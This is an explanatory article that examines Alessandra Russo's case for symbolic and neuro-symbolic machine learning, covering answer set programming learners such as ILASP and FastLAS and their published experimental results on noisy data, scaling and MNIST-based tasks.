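# Alessandra Russo's case that symbolic learning yields interpretable, verifiable AI

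## What Russo argues

Alessandra Russo is Professor of Applied Computational Logic at Imperial College London. She leads a research group there on symbolic learning, a kind of machine learning that produces explicit logical rules. She argues, mostly in talks, that AI for decisions where mistakes have serious consequences should learn such rules, because people can read them and software can check them.

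Russo came to Imperial as a PhD student in 1991 and became a professor in 2016, according to Imperial College London's *Head of the Department of Computing*, which announced her appointment to run that department from July 2024. She held the post until 2025. Her staff profile, Imperial College London's *Professor Alessandra Russo*, dates her group, SPIKE, to 2010. It also lists her as senior research adviser to ILASP Limited, a company that grew out of the group's rule-learning system ILASP and that her former student Mark Law runs. She co-directs a national doctoral training centre in "safe and trusted AI" and directs a research lab that Imperial shares with the information company Thomson Reuters.

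### Rules, networks and two kinds of checking

A logical rule is an if-then statement with an exact meaning. Russo, in *Symbolic Machine Learning for Interpretable AI*, a set of slides for the Royal Statistical Society from about the end of 2020, gives a family example:

daughter(X, Y) ← parent(Y, X), female(X)

The rule means that X is a daughter of Y if Y is a parent of X and X is female. X and Y can stand for any person, so this one rule covers every family.

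Symbolic learning is the search for rules such as "X is Y's daughter if Y is X's parent and X is female." To learn this rule, the system needs background knowledge, which people supply: Ann is the parent of Mary and Tom, Tom is the parent of Eve and Ian, and Ann, Mary and Eve are female. People also fix the hypothesis space, the set of rules that the learner may consider, which here has three members. They then provide four labelled examples: Mary is Ann's daughter and Eve is Tom's, but neither Tom nor Eve is Ann's daughter. The rule "X is Y's daughter if X is female" wrongly makes Eve a daughter of Ann, and "X is Y's daughter if Y is X's parent" wrongly makes Tom one. Only the rule with both conditions gets all four examples right. Formally, the learner searches the hypothesis space for a hypothesis H that, together with the background knowledge B, entails every positive example and no negative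 one.

A neural network stores what it has learned in the weights of a long calculation, which turns input numbers, such as the brightness of pixels, into output numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. Training adjusts these weights, often billions of them, until the outputs fit the examples. Nobody can expect to find a single weight that stands for "parent" or "female". Neuro-symbolic AI combines such networks with explicit symbols and logical reasoning. In one common arrangement, a network recognises the objects in an image and a reasoning system then applies rules to them.

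A model is interpretable if a person can read and follow its contents without a separate explanation added afterwards. It is verifiable if software can prove or refute a precisely stated property of it. For example, software can prove from the daughter rule alone that every daughter is female, because every use of the rule requires female(X). The rule alone does not guarantee that nobody is their own daughter. If someone entered the absurd fact that Ann is her own parent, Ann would come out as her own daughter. The proof also needs the family facts, or an added rule that nobody is their own parent. Most human readers would miss this because they know what a parent is and assume the missing rule without noticing.

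A model can be interpretable or verifiable without being both. No one can understand a program of fifty thousand rules as a whole, but software may still be able to prove things about it. A one-page hospital guideline in ordinary English is easy to read, but software can't prove anything about it because it has no formal meaning.

### From the inaugural lecture to 2026

Russo gave an early statement of her position in the abstract for her inaugural lecture, which Imperial College London published, probably in 2019. (The announcement is undated, but its biography of her lists conference duties for 2019 as current.) She objects to "black box" systems because people cannot easily tell what they have learned, how they learned it, or what influences their answers. She gives two examples of what should replace them. A tool for software engineers should predict faults, explain why a program is likely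 to be faulty, and suggest a repair. A personal recommender should reason about a user's preferences and past decisions. She argues that tasks like these rely on knowledge and small amounts of data, so the data-intensive methods of the time do not suit them, and that a knowledge-based approach is "key to holding AI to account".

The abstract refers to Russo in the third person, so the phrasing may be the university's. It treats accountability fairly narrowly, as people's ability to understand, control and reduce a system's biases, and doesn't address who should answer for a wrong decision, or to whom.

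In the slides of about 2020 the argument starts somewhere else, with human learning. Russo cites the cognitive scientists Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman and Joshua Tenenbaum for the idea that people learn by building models of the world. People use these models to predict and explain, revise them when new information arrives, and pass them on to others. Machine learning, she argues, has to do the same things if it is to reach human-like cognition. She grants that existing methods learn from unstructured data (images and text, for instance) and sometimes beat people at specific tasks. Then she lists five drawbacks:

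- they need a great deal of data;
- they do not generalise;
- they are vulnerable when the data they meet in use differ from the training data;
- the models they learn are not interpretable;
- they cannot use prior knowledge, or knowledge they have already learned.

Her heading for this list, "Machine Learning", is too broad, because a small decision tree is also machine learning and anyone can read one. The list is about deep learning, meaning neural networks with many layers. Language models can now use written knowledge from their prompts and do well on many tasks they weren't individually trained for, so "inability to generalise" and "cannot use prior knowledge" no longer hold as flatly as she put them. Her point about interpretability has held up much better.

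Russo's own wording has moved in the same direction. *Learning with Logic* (Russo, 2026), the abstract of a talk she gave at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore on 12 June 2026, opens by granting AI "remarkable capabilities across a wide range of tasks". She writes that concerns about interpretability, robustness and *reliable* generalisation hold back its use in high-stakes domains. Her complaints no longer include the need for huge datasets or the inability to use knowledge.

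Russo's remedy changed more visibly. In the inaugural abstract, she contrasts knowledge with data-intensive learning, though her phrase "not just a data-intensive approach" leaves room for both. By the end of 2020, she listed "requires structured data" as the outstanding limitation of her group's newest learner and sketched a design in which deep learning supplies the input to a symbolic learner. Her remaining tasks included an end-to-end version of that design and better handling of uncertainty. In *Advances on Symbolic Machine Learning and Recent Applications to Software Engineering*, an April 2024 keynote to a software engineering conference, she presented the combination as a way to learn "complex interpretable knowledge from unstructured data". In the Singapore abstract, she starts from this combination, arguing that the problems of high-stakes AI call for methods that integrate data-driven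 learning with explicit knowledge.

Imperial College London dates Russo's neuro-symbolic research from 2018, before the probable date of the inaugural lecture. She seems to have been doing this work before she argued for it publicly, so the shift in her public case may not reflect much of a change of mind.

Her newest role fits this case less well. The lab with Thomson Reuters, which formally launched in May 2026, works on large language models. In *Imperial and Thomson Reuters pioneer technical approach*, Silverman describes its first big result, a contribution to Thomson, a model that Thomson Reuters built on the open model Qwen for $40 million. The techniques include blending the weights of old and new versions of a network so that it keeps its earlier skills. The article describes no use of learned logical rules, so Thomson's performance is not evidence for or against symbolic learning.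 Russo commented that AI needs more than "ever-larger models and ever-greater computing power", and said it also needs deep expertise in the field of use and an understanding of real-world contexts.

Langley (2026) reports in *Imperial and Thomson Reuters mark launch of five-year Frontier AI partnership* that Russo asked at the lab's launch how to build systems that are "reliably truthful", how to share the gains from AI broadly, and how to keep meaningful human oversight of systems that act autonomously. She also called for AI that is "democratically legitimate". She did not tie these aims to a particular method or to a position on regulation.

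### The argument in five premises

Russo makes different parts of the argument in different places. Assembled, it goes like this:

1. High-stakes decisions need models that people can inspect.
2. Neural networks do not provide such models.
3. Learned logical rules do.
4. A learner can find these rules from few examples, even when some of the examples are wrong.
5. Where the data are images or text, neural networks can supply the perception that rules lack.

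So AI for high-stakes use should learn rules, with neural networks in front of them where the input requires it.

Imperial College London's *Intelligible AI (IAI)*, the web page of an initiative that Russo leads, states the first premise most plainly. It warns that wrong decisions could have "unintended, dangerous, or catastrophic consequences" for some tasks, in fields including healthcare, policing, and security and defence. Her Singapore abstract puts the premise more gently, saying that clinicians should get recommendations that are "meaningful and auditable". Neither text includes an argument against the obvious alternative of trusting a system on its record. Doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials show that they work. A defender of the premise can reply that a trial only covers the conditions of the trial, and Russo's concern with decisions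 that "generalise reliably beyond the conditions they were trained on" suggests a similar view. A readable rule can also fail under new conditions, but someone reading it might foresee the failure.

The fullest recent statement of the second premise is in *A Survey of Neurosymbolic Answer Set Programming* (Rader and Russo, 2025), a review of systems that join neural networks to the logic language Russo's group uses. Rader and Russo write that neural models are black boxes and "lack formal guarantees". They add that the models lack explicit reasoning, which leads to inconsistent answers and invented facts. The criticism about reasoning is the weaker one today, since language models can write long mathematical proofs that checking software accepts. The black-box criticism still holds, because checking a proof line by line does not tell anyone what the network will do with the next question.

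The third premise contains two claims, one about readability and one about verification. Russo's rough test for readability, given in a 2024 keynote abstract, is that people can translate learned rules into natural language and understand them. Translation is the easier part. Whether people understand the result depends on how many rules there are and how they interact, and has to be tested in experiments on people. In the slides, Russo states without conditions that symbolic models "can be automatically verified", but in the survey, Rader and Russo make guarantees depend on the model's formal representation. That condition is needed because some logical languages are so expressive that no program can settle every question about them. The slides report accuracy and running times for learned models, but no proof that any of them has a safety property.

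Russo spends much of the slide deck on what readable rules can express, since they would be of little use if they could express only trivial things. She argues that acting in the real world requires default assumptions, such as that a robot's attempt to put something down succeeds unless a certain movement came shortly before. Correct and safe decisions require constraints, which are rules that forbid combinations of facts. Her example is Sudoku, where no column may contain the same number twice. Helping people decide requires preferences ranked by priority. For example, a traveller may want above all to avoid walking through high-crime areas, then to take few buses, then to walk less. The claim about constraints matters most for the safety argument, but a constraint learned from examples is a generalisation and could be wrong. A safety engineer usually wants a constraint that someone has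 set in advance.

Russo defends the fourth premise, and the practicality of symbolic learning more widely, against three "misconceptions": that models with defaults, constraints and preferences are too complex for a general-purpose system to learn efficiently, that errors in the data defeat symbolic learning, and that it cannot cope with large datasets or hypothesis spaces. She says ILASP overcomes the first two problems and presents FastLAS, a faster system for a narrower class of rules, as the answer to the third. But five years later Rader and Russo wrote that symbolic methods "struggle to deal with real-world, noisy data" and often scale exponentially with the size of the problem. The two accounts probably conflict partly because they use terms differently. The errors in the slides are wrong labels on tidy examples, such as a traveller who picks the journey she likes less, while the survey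 counts raw images and text as real-world data. The disagreement about scale is harder to reconcile.

The claim that symbolic learning works from few examples also needs a qualification. Four examples were enough for the daughter rule because people had already supplied the family facts, the concepts of parent and female, and a list of only three candidate rules. The survey lists reliance on hand-written background knowledge, and the need for heavy restrictions on the search for rules, among the weaknesses of current neuro-symbolic systems. The method therefore needs less data partly because experts do more of the work. That may be worthwhile in medicine, where patients with a rare disease are few and specialists can state a lot of what they know.

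The fifth premise addresses a limitation that is clear from the slides. In one demonstration, a rule learner detects when people in a video are meeting, but it relies on other software to extract each person's position from the video first. Using a neural network for that step lets the system start from raw data, but it also brings back the problem in the second premise. A doctor could agree with the rule "refer the patient if the scan contains a lesion" and still have no way to inspect how the network decided that there was a lesion.

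## How rules are learned from examples

In the family example, one rule got all four examples right. This rarely happens with real data, because some labels are wrong and most everyday rules have exceptions. Russo's group handles both problems by learning programs in answer set programming (ASP), a logic language in which people write a problem as rules and a solver computes the solutions, called answer sets.

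### Answer sets and the cost of a hypothesis

An answer set is a collection of facts that satisfies every rule of a program and contains nothing that the rules do not justify. Take a program with one fact, that Tweety is a bird, and one rule:

flies(X) ← bird(X), not abnormal(X)

The "not" is negation as failure, which means the solver treats any statement it cannot derive as false. Testing a candidate set of facts involves deleting every rule with a "not" condition that the candidate contradicts, then removing the "not" conditions from the other rules. The candidate is an answer set if it is the smallest set that satisfies the resulting rules. Here nothing makes Tweety abnormal, so the only answer set contains the facts that Tweety is a bird and that Tweety flies. If someone adds that Tweety is abnormal, perhaps because Tweety is a penguin, it no longer follows that Tweety flies. A program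 can also have several answer sets (a coin may land heads or tails) or none (a Sudoku with no solution).

Learning from answer sets (LAS) is the reverse problem of finding a program from examples of what its answer sets should and should not look like. A LAS task consists of background knowledge B, a hypothesis space S_M, positive examples E⁺ and negative examples E⁻. A hypothesis H is any set of rules from S_M. It covers a positive example if at least one answer set of B and H together agrees with the example, and it covers a negative example if no answer set does. Law, Russo and Broda (2018), in *Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs from Noisy Examples*, gave each example a penalty and defined the cost of a hypothesis as:

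cost(H) = length of H + total penalty of the examples that H does not cover

The learner looks for the hypothesis with the lowest cost. An infinite penalty makes an example compulsory.

Russo's slides present the family example without penalties, so the numbers below are only illustrative. A rule's length is one for its head (the part before the arrow) plus one for each condition.

| Hypothesis | Length | Wrong examples | Cost, penalty 10 | Cost, penalty 1 |
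|---|---|---|---|---|
| X is Y's daughter if Y is X's parent and X is female | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| X is Y's daughter if X is female | 2 | 1 | 12 | 3 |
| X is Y's daughter if Y is X's parent | 2 | 1 | 12 | 3 |
| No rule at all | 0 | 2 | 20 | 2 |

With a penalty of 10, the correct rule has the best score by a wide margin. With a penalty of 1, learning nothing and treating both daughters as errors scores best. A penalty of 2 is enough to make the correct rule score best again. More data would have the same effect, because every example carries its own penalty, so ten copies of each example at a penalty of 1 count the same as one copy at 10.

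ILASP, the group's most expressive LAS system, turns the learning task into an answer set program and solves it repeatedly until its best answer sets correspond to the best hypotheses. Unlike many rival systems, ILASP guarantees a hypothesis of the lowest possible cost.

### Defaults, constraints and preferences

Russo's case against the first of her three "misconceptions", that a general-purpose system cannot learn expressive rules efficiently, starts from what ASP can write down. Her robot's default looks like this:

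succeeds(putdown, T) ← not happened(move(loc1, loc2), T−2)

Here T−2 means two time steps before the attempt. Defaults complicate learning. Many older systems learn one rule at a time and set aside the examples it explains. But when rules can have exceptions, a later rule may undo an earlier conclusion, as a new rule about penguins would, and the examples already set aside need checking again. A learner for such programs therefore has to judge the hypothesis as a whole.

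A constraint is a rule without a head. In the Sudoku rule for columns, V is a value and C1 and C2 are cells:

← value(V, C1), value(V, C2), same_col(C1, C2), C1 ≠ C2

(Russo's slide leaves out the last condition, so her version works only if same_col never pairs a cell with itself.)

Preferences take the form of weak constraints, which rank answer sets without ruling any out. The traveller's three preferences look like this:

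```
:~ mode(Leg, walk), crime_rating(Leg, R), R > 4. [1@3, Leg]
:~ mode(Leg, bus). [1@2, Leg]
:~ mode(Leg, walk), distance(Leg, D). [D@1, Leg]
```

The brackets give a penalty and, after the @, a priority. In one of Russo's examples, journey A has a 2 km walk through an area with a crime rating of 2, and journey B has a 1 km walk through an area with a rating of 5. Each also has one bus ride. B has a penalty of 1 at priority 3 and A has none, so A ranks above B despite twice the walking. A journey with two buses and no walking would rank below A because its penalty at priority 2 is higher.

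ASP also has choice rules, which let the solver decide whether something holds. Law and colleagues combined these devices in a program that recognises Hamiltonian graphs. A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, here one-way, and it is Hamiltonian if some round trip along the edges visits every node exactly once. The program has five rules:

```
0 {in(X, Y)} 1 ← edge(X, Y)
reach(Y) ← in(1, Y)
reach(Z) ← in(Y, Z), reach(Y)
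← node(X), not reach(X)
← in(X, Y), in(X, Z), Y ≠ Z
```

The solver may put any edge into the trip or leave it out. A node counts as reached if the trip leads to it from node 1, directly or through other reached nodes. The two constraints reject any trip that misses a node or leaves a node by two different edges. If an answer set remains, the graph is Hamiltonian.

Most earlier learners could not have found the last two rules. They required only that at least one answer set agree with each example. A constraint can only remove answer sets, so it never helps to meet that requirement, and a learner that prefers short programs will always drop it. LAS also uses negative examples, which no answer set may match, so the learner keeps a constraint when it is needed to remove the answer sets that do. In *The Complexity and Generality of Learning Answer Set Programs* (2018), Law, Russo and Broda proved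 that LAS can learn programs that these earlier frameworks cannot learn, whatever examples they are given. Rader and Russo take the result to show that learning in ASP is the most general of the frameworks for learning logic programs.

That theorem describes what a learner could find with unlimited time. Even for rules without variables, deciding whether a LAS task has any solution is Σ₂ᴾ-complete, which computer scientists believe is harder than NP-complete. Law and colleagues proved that allowing for wrong labels does not raise this complexity. Russo is right that a general-purpose system can learn these kinds of rules, but her claim that it does so "efficiently" holds only while the hypothesis space is small. The ILASP versions she describes begin by writing out every rule in that space.

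### Wrong labels and small datasets

In 2018 the computer scientists Evans and Grefenstette wrote that a rule learner given mislabelled examples "will not be able to learn the intended rule". This is true of systems that must fit every example. Law and colleagues set out to refute the general claim with ILASP3, a version of their system designed to learn from examples with penalties.

Their journey experiments used simulated travellers. For each task, they picked one to three weak constraints as the traveller's true preferences and generated up to 200 pairs of journeys. The traveller preferred one journey in half the pairs and liked both equally in the other half. The researchers gave 5%, 10% or 20% of the pairs the wrong label and set every pair's penalty at 1. Average accuracy over 50 tasks exceeded 90% even with 20% wrong labels, and learning from 200 pairs took just over a minute. The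 results at 20% were so close to those at 5% that the team checked whether the hypothesis space was too narrow for the learner to go wrong. Accuracy dropped to just under 80% with 40% wrong labels, which showed that the space was wide enough for the learner to make mistakes.

For the Hamiltonian experiments, they generated between 20 and 200 random graphs of one to four nodes, half of them Hamiltonian, and again mislabelled up to 20%. They repeated each experiment 50 times and tested every learned program on 1,000 new graphs. Accuracy was again well over 90% with 20% wrong labels, although the learner needed more graphs to reach that accuracy as the errors increased.

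Both experiments made learning easier because the correct program was always in the hypothesis space and the errors fell at random. A harder test used real answers from 60 people who had each compared ten cars in pairs, sometimes contradicting themselves. ILASP3 correctly predicted 88.0% of the comparisons the researchers held back, against 83.2% for a support vector machine (a standard statistical classifier) and 74.7% for a decision tree. Many of those held-back answers could be inferred from the others, since someone who prefers car 1 to car 2 and car 2 to car 3 will usually prefer car 1 to car 3. When the researchers instead held back every comparison involving one particular car, ILASP3 still predicted 86.3% correctly.

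Russo reports in her slides that ILASP2, an earlier version, reached 80% accuracy on journey preferences from only 8 examples. The small vocabulary helps explain this. In the 2018 version of the task, a preference could have at most three conditions, drawn from a short list of attributes such as mode of transport, distance and crime rating.

Wrong labels do more harm when there are few examples. Suppose someone mislabels Tom as Ann's daughter in the family example. The rule "X is Y's daughter if Y is X's parent" now fits all four examples at a cost of 2. The correct rule costs 3 plus the penalty for the example it misses, so it loses whatever the penalty is. A learner can tolerate wrong labels when it has enough correct examples to outweigh them.

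The learned rules also depend on the penalty given to each example, as they did in the illustration. CAVIAR is the video dataset behind the meeting demonstration in Russo's slides. Human annotators marked who was meeting, and the task is to learn when meetings begin and end. Of 24,530 pairs of consecutive moments, only 22 contain a change in who is meeting. Law and colleagues gave those 22 a penalty of 100, because ILASP3 would probably have treated them all as errors and learned nothing if every pair had a penalty of 1. So a person had to decide beforehand that the rare cases were the important ones. In medicine or plant safety, where the rare cases are usually the dangerous ones, a person must also decide how much risk is acceptable, because the learner cannot.

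Sensor errors are harder to deal with than a few random wrong labels. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) used ILASP to learn the steps of a task, such as fetching coffee and taking it to an office, from a simulated agent's sensor readings as it moved around a grid. In one calculation, the coffee sensor is right 99% of the time whether or not there is coffee. Because only 2 of the 108 squares have coffee, there are many more chances for a false alarm than for a correct detection, and the probability that coffee is present when the sensor detects it is only 65%.

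In the experiments, their method usually succeeded where an older ILASP-based method, which treated sensor readings as correct, failed. But when detections were only 80% reliable, performance began to fall once the task required visiting four places in order, and it dropped drastically at five. The chance of recording a run without error shrinks exponentially with the length of the task. The team also had to tune the penalties, choosing a total budget of 3,200 after a random search between 100 and 10,000.

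Russo's rebuttal therefore refutes the claim that symbolic learning cannot cope with errors at all. It does not show that the same settings will work on another dataset, or that eight examples are enough when two of them might be wrong.

### How FastLAS shrinks the search

The number of possible hypotheses grows very quickly with the number of conditions and rules. In an example from Russo's slides, the task is to learn rules for when a phone should accept a call. With 5,000 possible conditions, four conditions per rule and ten rules per hypothesis, there are about 10¹⁴⁷ hypotheses. ILASP lists every possible rule rather than every hypothesis, but even the rules can be too numerous to list.

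FastLAS builds only the rules that could matter. Law, Russo and colleagues, in *FastLAS*, a conference paper from 2020, give the algorithm, and Law, Russo and colleagues (2020), in *FastLAS*, the talk that went with it, work through an example in bare letters. It is easier to follow with meanings attached. Suppose that the system must learn when to take a hat and when to take an umbrella. On a day with nothing to report, the right answer was the hat. On a rainy Tuesday and a rainy Thursday it was the umbrella. A rule may require rain, forbid it or ignore it, and the same goes for snow. It may require or ignore Tuesday, and require or ignore Thursday. With two possible conclusions, this makes 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 72 rules, and ILASP would write out all of them. FastLAS takes four steps instead:

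1. It builds the most specific rule for each example: hat if no rain and no snow; umbrella if rain, no snow and Tuesday; umbrella if rain, no snow and Thursday.
2. It adds what several of these rules have in common: umbrella if rain and no snow.
3. It shortens each rule as far as it can without producing a wrong answer on any example. The results are "hat if no rain" and "umbrella if rain".
4. It searches for the best hypothesis among these two rules.

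This pruning provably always keeps at least one of the best hypotheses, so FastLAS gives the same guarantee as ILASP on the tasks it accepts.

They compared the two systems and a rival, OLED, on CAVIAR. OLED revises its rules as it goes through the data and does not guarantee the best result. The F1 score combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases detected, and a perfect score is 1.

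| System | Rules in the hypothesis space | F1 | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLED | Not listed in advance | 0.792 | 107 s |
| ILASP3 | 3,370 | 0.837 | 523.3 s |
| FastLAS | More than 2⁴⁴ (about 17.6 trillion) | 0.907 | 263.8 s |

FastLAS took half as long as ILASP3, even though its hypothesis space was about five billion times larger. The larger space mattered because the rules FastLAS learned were outside the small space that ILASP3 could handle. On another task, splitting sentences into phrases, FastLAS took 4.5 seconds for 500 examples and ILASP3 took 1,051 seconds, with similar accuracy.

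FastLAS also lets people score rules by their own criteria instead of by length. Short rules tend to be general, and a general rule about who may open a file lets more people open it. In tests on access records from a project-management system, a score that encouraged general rules raised the share of legitimate requests accepted from 90.5% to 99.1%, but the share of accepted requests that were legitimate fell from 95.1% to 91.7%. A hospital emergency ward might tolerate more wrongly accepted requests than a bank would, to avoid refusing legitimate ones.

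FastLAS gained its speed by being less expressive. The first version could not learn recursive rules (rules that refer back to themselves, as the one for "reach" does), choice rules or new predicates, meaning concepts that the learner defines for itself. Every program had to have exactly one answer set. FastLAS could learn defaults but not preferences, and it could express a constraint only as an ordinary rule with a conclusion such as "invalid". It could not learn the Hamiltonian program. So in 2020 Russo still needed one system to answer the objection about expressiveness and another to answer the objection about scale.

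This may not matter for many purposes. Rader and Russo point out that many tasks in the neuro-symbolic literature involve programs as simple as addition and don't use ASP's extra expressiveness, so a more restricted and faster language would suit them better. A second release in 2021 also loosened the restrictions. It can learn rules for concepts that the examples do not label directly, according to the project's web page, *FastLAS*.

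### Both systems in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use ILASP, but it is still limited in the size of the learning tasks it can handle. In October 2026, Parac and colleagues called it state of the art, yet they kept their learning tasks small by allowing at most ten stages per task and one link between any two stages. The older ILASP-based method in their comparison failed to learn to touch balls of four colours in order, even with perfect sensors. Their training setup gave it all the conflicting examples at once, which made the learning task so large that the method ran out of time.

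DisPLAS extends FastLAS by attaching a probability to each rule, which addresses the handling of uncertainty, a task Russo had left open in 2020. Amblard, Groll and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection in Chemical Processes Using Symbolic Machine Learning*, tested it on a simulated plant that makes ethylene oxide, a flammable gas. They caused six kinds of failure that operators cannot observe directly, such as a leak before the compressor, and used DisPLAS to identify each from sensor readings six seconds later. DisPLAS scored 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The best of five standard methods scored 0.89 and a small neural network 0.83. DisPLAS had the highest score in four of the five distinct settings tested. In the other, it scored 0.94 against 0.97 for the best method, when every method could use all the recorded plant measurements rather than the few that a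 real plant would normally provide.

The learned models were compact, with one or two rules per failure and about three conditions per rule. They also needed little data. Ten simulated runs per failure gave a score of 0.93, which supports Russo's claim about small datasets. Oddly, 125 runs gave a lower score, 0.87, and the team does not explain why. Some rules look too closely fitted to the simulator. One assigns probability 1 to a cooling-water valve being stuck closed whenever a certain temperature is between 165 and 166 °C.

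Learning usually took five to ten minutes and at most two hours. That is manageable for one process with a handful of failures, but a real plant has far more processes and failures. Several failures can also occur at once, a case the study excluded. Amblard and colleagues call for "radically improving scalability", either by splitting the problem into parts or by using neural networks.

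## How neural networks are joined to learned rules

ILASP and FastLAS can only learn from examples that someone has written as logical facts. They can't use a photograph of a Sudoku puzzle until something turns it into statements such as "the cell in row 1, column 3 contains a 4". Russo named this limitation in her slides from about 2020. Around the same time, in *NSL*, Cunnington, Russo and colleagues (2020) put a trained neural network in front of FastLAS, so that the network supplied the facts and FastLAS learned the rules. The group has since built several similar systems, which differ mainly in how much people have to supply.

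### From two images to a sum

The field's standard exercise is MNIST addition. MNIST is a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and the task is to add the digits in two of them. Suppose the images show a 5 and a 6. A typical system, as Rader and Russo describe it, works like this:

1. The network turns each image into ten probabilities, one per digit. It might give the first image 0.9 for 5 and 0.1 for 3, and the second 0.8 for 6 and 0.2 for 8.
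2. The system picks the most probable digit for each image and records two facts, digit(1, 5) and digit(2, 6).
3. A solver applies the rule result(Z) ← digit(1, X), digit(2, Y), Z = X + Y.
4. The answer is 11.

A person can read the rule and the two facts. If the answer is wrong, they can see whether the network misread an image, but not why.

Training the network is easy if every image has a digit label. It is much harder if the data say only that two images add up to 11. The digits are then latent concepts, and eight pairs fit the label, from 2 + 9 to 9 + 2. NeurASP, a 2020 system from outside Russo's group, deals with this by having a person write the addition rule. A solver lists the eight pairs, and training raises their total probability:

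P(11) = sum of p₁(a) × p₂(b) over all pairs with a + b = 11

With the probabilities above, the pair (5, 6) contributes 0.72 and the pair (3, 8) contributes 0.02, so P(11) is 0.74. Training on this example also gives a little support to the wrong pair. The network can learn the right digits only because it trains on thousands of examples. Images of 5 appear in pairs with many different sums, and some sums determine both digits, since only 0 + 0 makes 0 and only 9 + 9 makes 18.

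### Learning rules from a trained network

FFNSL, the successor to NSL, avoids this problem by using a network already trained on labelled concepts. It writes the network's most probable readings as facts and passes them to ILASP or FastLAS, together with the label for the whole example. The lowest confidence among these readings determines the penalty for ignoring that example. If the least certain digit on a Sudoku board has a confidence of 0.87, the penalty is 88.

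In *FFNSL*, Cunnington, Law and colleagues (2021) tested the system on Sudoku boards made of MNIST images. It was given 320 partly filled boards, half of them valid, and had to learn what makes a board invalid. The researchers made each invalid board by changing one digit so that it repeated another in its row, column or block. They then rotated the digits by 90 degrees in a growing share of the training boards. The network had been trained only on upright digits and often misread the rotated ones.

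With upright digits, FFNSL learned three rules, one each for rows, columns and blocks. Each works like Russo's Sudoku constraint for columns, except that two matching cells lead to the conclusion "invalid". On 4×4 boards, the rules' accuracy did not deteriorate until about 80% of the training boards had rotated digits. On 9×9 boards, the threshold was about 95%. A neural network and a random forest (which combines the predictions of many decision trees) needed 100 times as many boards to come close to FFNSL's accuracy on the 4×4 task, and failed completely on the 9×9 one.

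Part of this advantage came from FFNSL's background knowledge of which cells shared a row, column or block. The random forest did about as well as FFNSL on the 9×9 boards when the researchers gave it more help than FFNSL had, by telling it whether matching digits shared a row, column or block. But FFNSL outperformed the other methods on the 4×4 boards even after the researchers replaced its explicit facts about the grid with more general ones.

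When every 4×4 training board had rotated digits, one rule FFNSL learned was that a board is invalid if a block contains three different cells. Every block does, so the learned program rejects every board, and anyone who reads the rule can see that it is useless.

These scores are for the learned rules alone, which the researchers tested on the true digits. The whole system also has to read the test images, and on 9×9 boards it misclassified most of the test boards with rotated digits, even when its rules were good. The network read 99.3% of upright digits correctly, but at that rate it would read every digit on a board with 30 filled cells correctly only about 80% of the time. The 100% that Rader and Russo list for FFNSL on both board sizes is not comparable with scores for whole systems because, as they point out, it leaves out the network's errors.

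The penalties also depend on the network assigning low confidence to readings that are likely to be wrong. In another experiment, FFNSL had to learn the rules of a card game from photographs of the cards. When Cunnington and colleagues switched from a standard deck to one with Captain America designs, the network identified only 7% of the cards correctly, yet 96% of its readings had a confidence of at least 0.95. A network designed to express uncertainty was about as inaccurate, but only 10% of its readings had confidence that high.

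Consistent errors do more damage than scattered ones because they look like a pattern. When 95% of the training examples used a harder version of the Captain America deck, the ordinary network read nearly 60% of the cards as kings. ILASP then learned the correct rule about higher-ranked cards in only 24% of runs, compared with 72% when it used the other network.

### Learning the network and the rules together

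FFNSL needs labelled concepts, and NeurASP needs a person to write the rules. If neither is available, the system has to learn the concepts and the rules at once, which Rader and Russo call a chicken-and-egg problem. The network needs a rule to work out which digits could produce a sum, but the rule learner needs the digits to find the rule. The network and the rule can also both be wrong in ways that cancel out. If a network read every digit d as 9 − d, the rule 18 − X − Y would still give the right sums.

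*Neuro-Symbolic Learning of Answer Set Programs from Raw Data* (Cunnington, Law and colleagues, 2022) describes NSIL, a system that starts by guessing a short rule that could produce every label in the data, regardless of what the images show. If the labels are sums of two digits, they run from 0 to 18. Subtracting one digit from another never gives more than 9, and multiplying two digits never gives 13, so addition is the only one of the three operations that fits. NSIL trains the network with this rule for one pass through the data, then uses the results to make new examples for the rule learner. If the network reads images labelled 3 as a 1 and a 2 with 98% confidence, the example "1 and 2 give 3" gets a weight of 98. The learner then keeps or replaces its rule, and the cycle repeats.

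This works well when the first guess is good. After training on 24,000 pairs of digit images labelled only with the digits' sum, the network classified 98.9% of single digits correctly, about one percentage point below the best networks trained on digit labels. NSIL also learned a program for the hitting set problem, which is to find a small selection of elements that includes at least one from every set in a collection. The training labels showed only whether such a selection existed, but the learned program can list every such selection.

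NSIL can fail if its first guess at a rule is wrong. When Charalambous, Aspis and Russo (2023), in *NeuralFastLAS*, tested NSIL on learning the sum of three digits, it got 8% of the answers right. Formulas such as a × a + b can also produce every number from 0 to 27, so NSIL could start with the wrong formula and train the network to fit it. The network read only 12% of the digits correctly, barely better than chance.

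NeuralFastLAS uses FastLAS's pruning to find the rules that might be needed, trains the network with all of them while learning a probability for each, and only then chooses the final rules. It scored 96.3% on the three-digit task (the survey's table has 93%) and took less than a minute, compared with 18 minutes for NSIL. But like the first version of FastLAS, it cannot learn recursive rules.

Charalambous and colleagues also proved that NeuralFastLAS finds the correct rules if its network trains "almost perfectly". This condition is so strict that, with 1,000 examples and a correct hypothesis of length 4, the network could give all the wrong readings of an example a combined probability of at most about 10⁻¹⁷³⁷. They note that the system can find the right rules without meeting this condition, and it did so in their experiments. The experiments therefore support the method much more than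 the theorem does.

### Clusters, foundation models and rule-shaped networks

Embed2Sym, which the group introduced in 2022, keeps the hand-written rule but trains its network differently. As Rader and Russo explain, one part of the network turns each image into a list of numbers, and another part combines the lists to predict the sum. Images of the same digit tend to produce similar lists, so Embed2Sym sorts the lists into ten clusters. A solver then matches clusters to digits so that the hand-written addition rule gets as many sums right as possible. After that, the rule does the adding, and a person can replace it with subtraction without retraining the network.

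This avoids listing every combination of digits that fits a sum. The most common sum has 10 such combinations for two digits, 670 for four and 55,252 for six. NeurASP scored 98% when adding four digits and ran out of time at six. Embed2Sym scored 94% at six, 92% at eight and 66% at thirty.

Despite the drop to 66%, the network reads single digits almost as well in the longer task. A network that reads 98.6% of digits correctly gets all thirty right about 66% of the time, and the score at eight digits implies about 99.0% per digit. Embed2Sym does worse when there are many concepts to tell apart. In a card game with ten players and 52 different cards, it picked the winner 17% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

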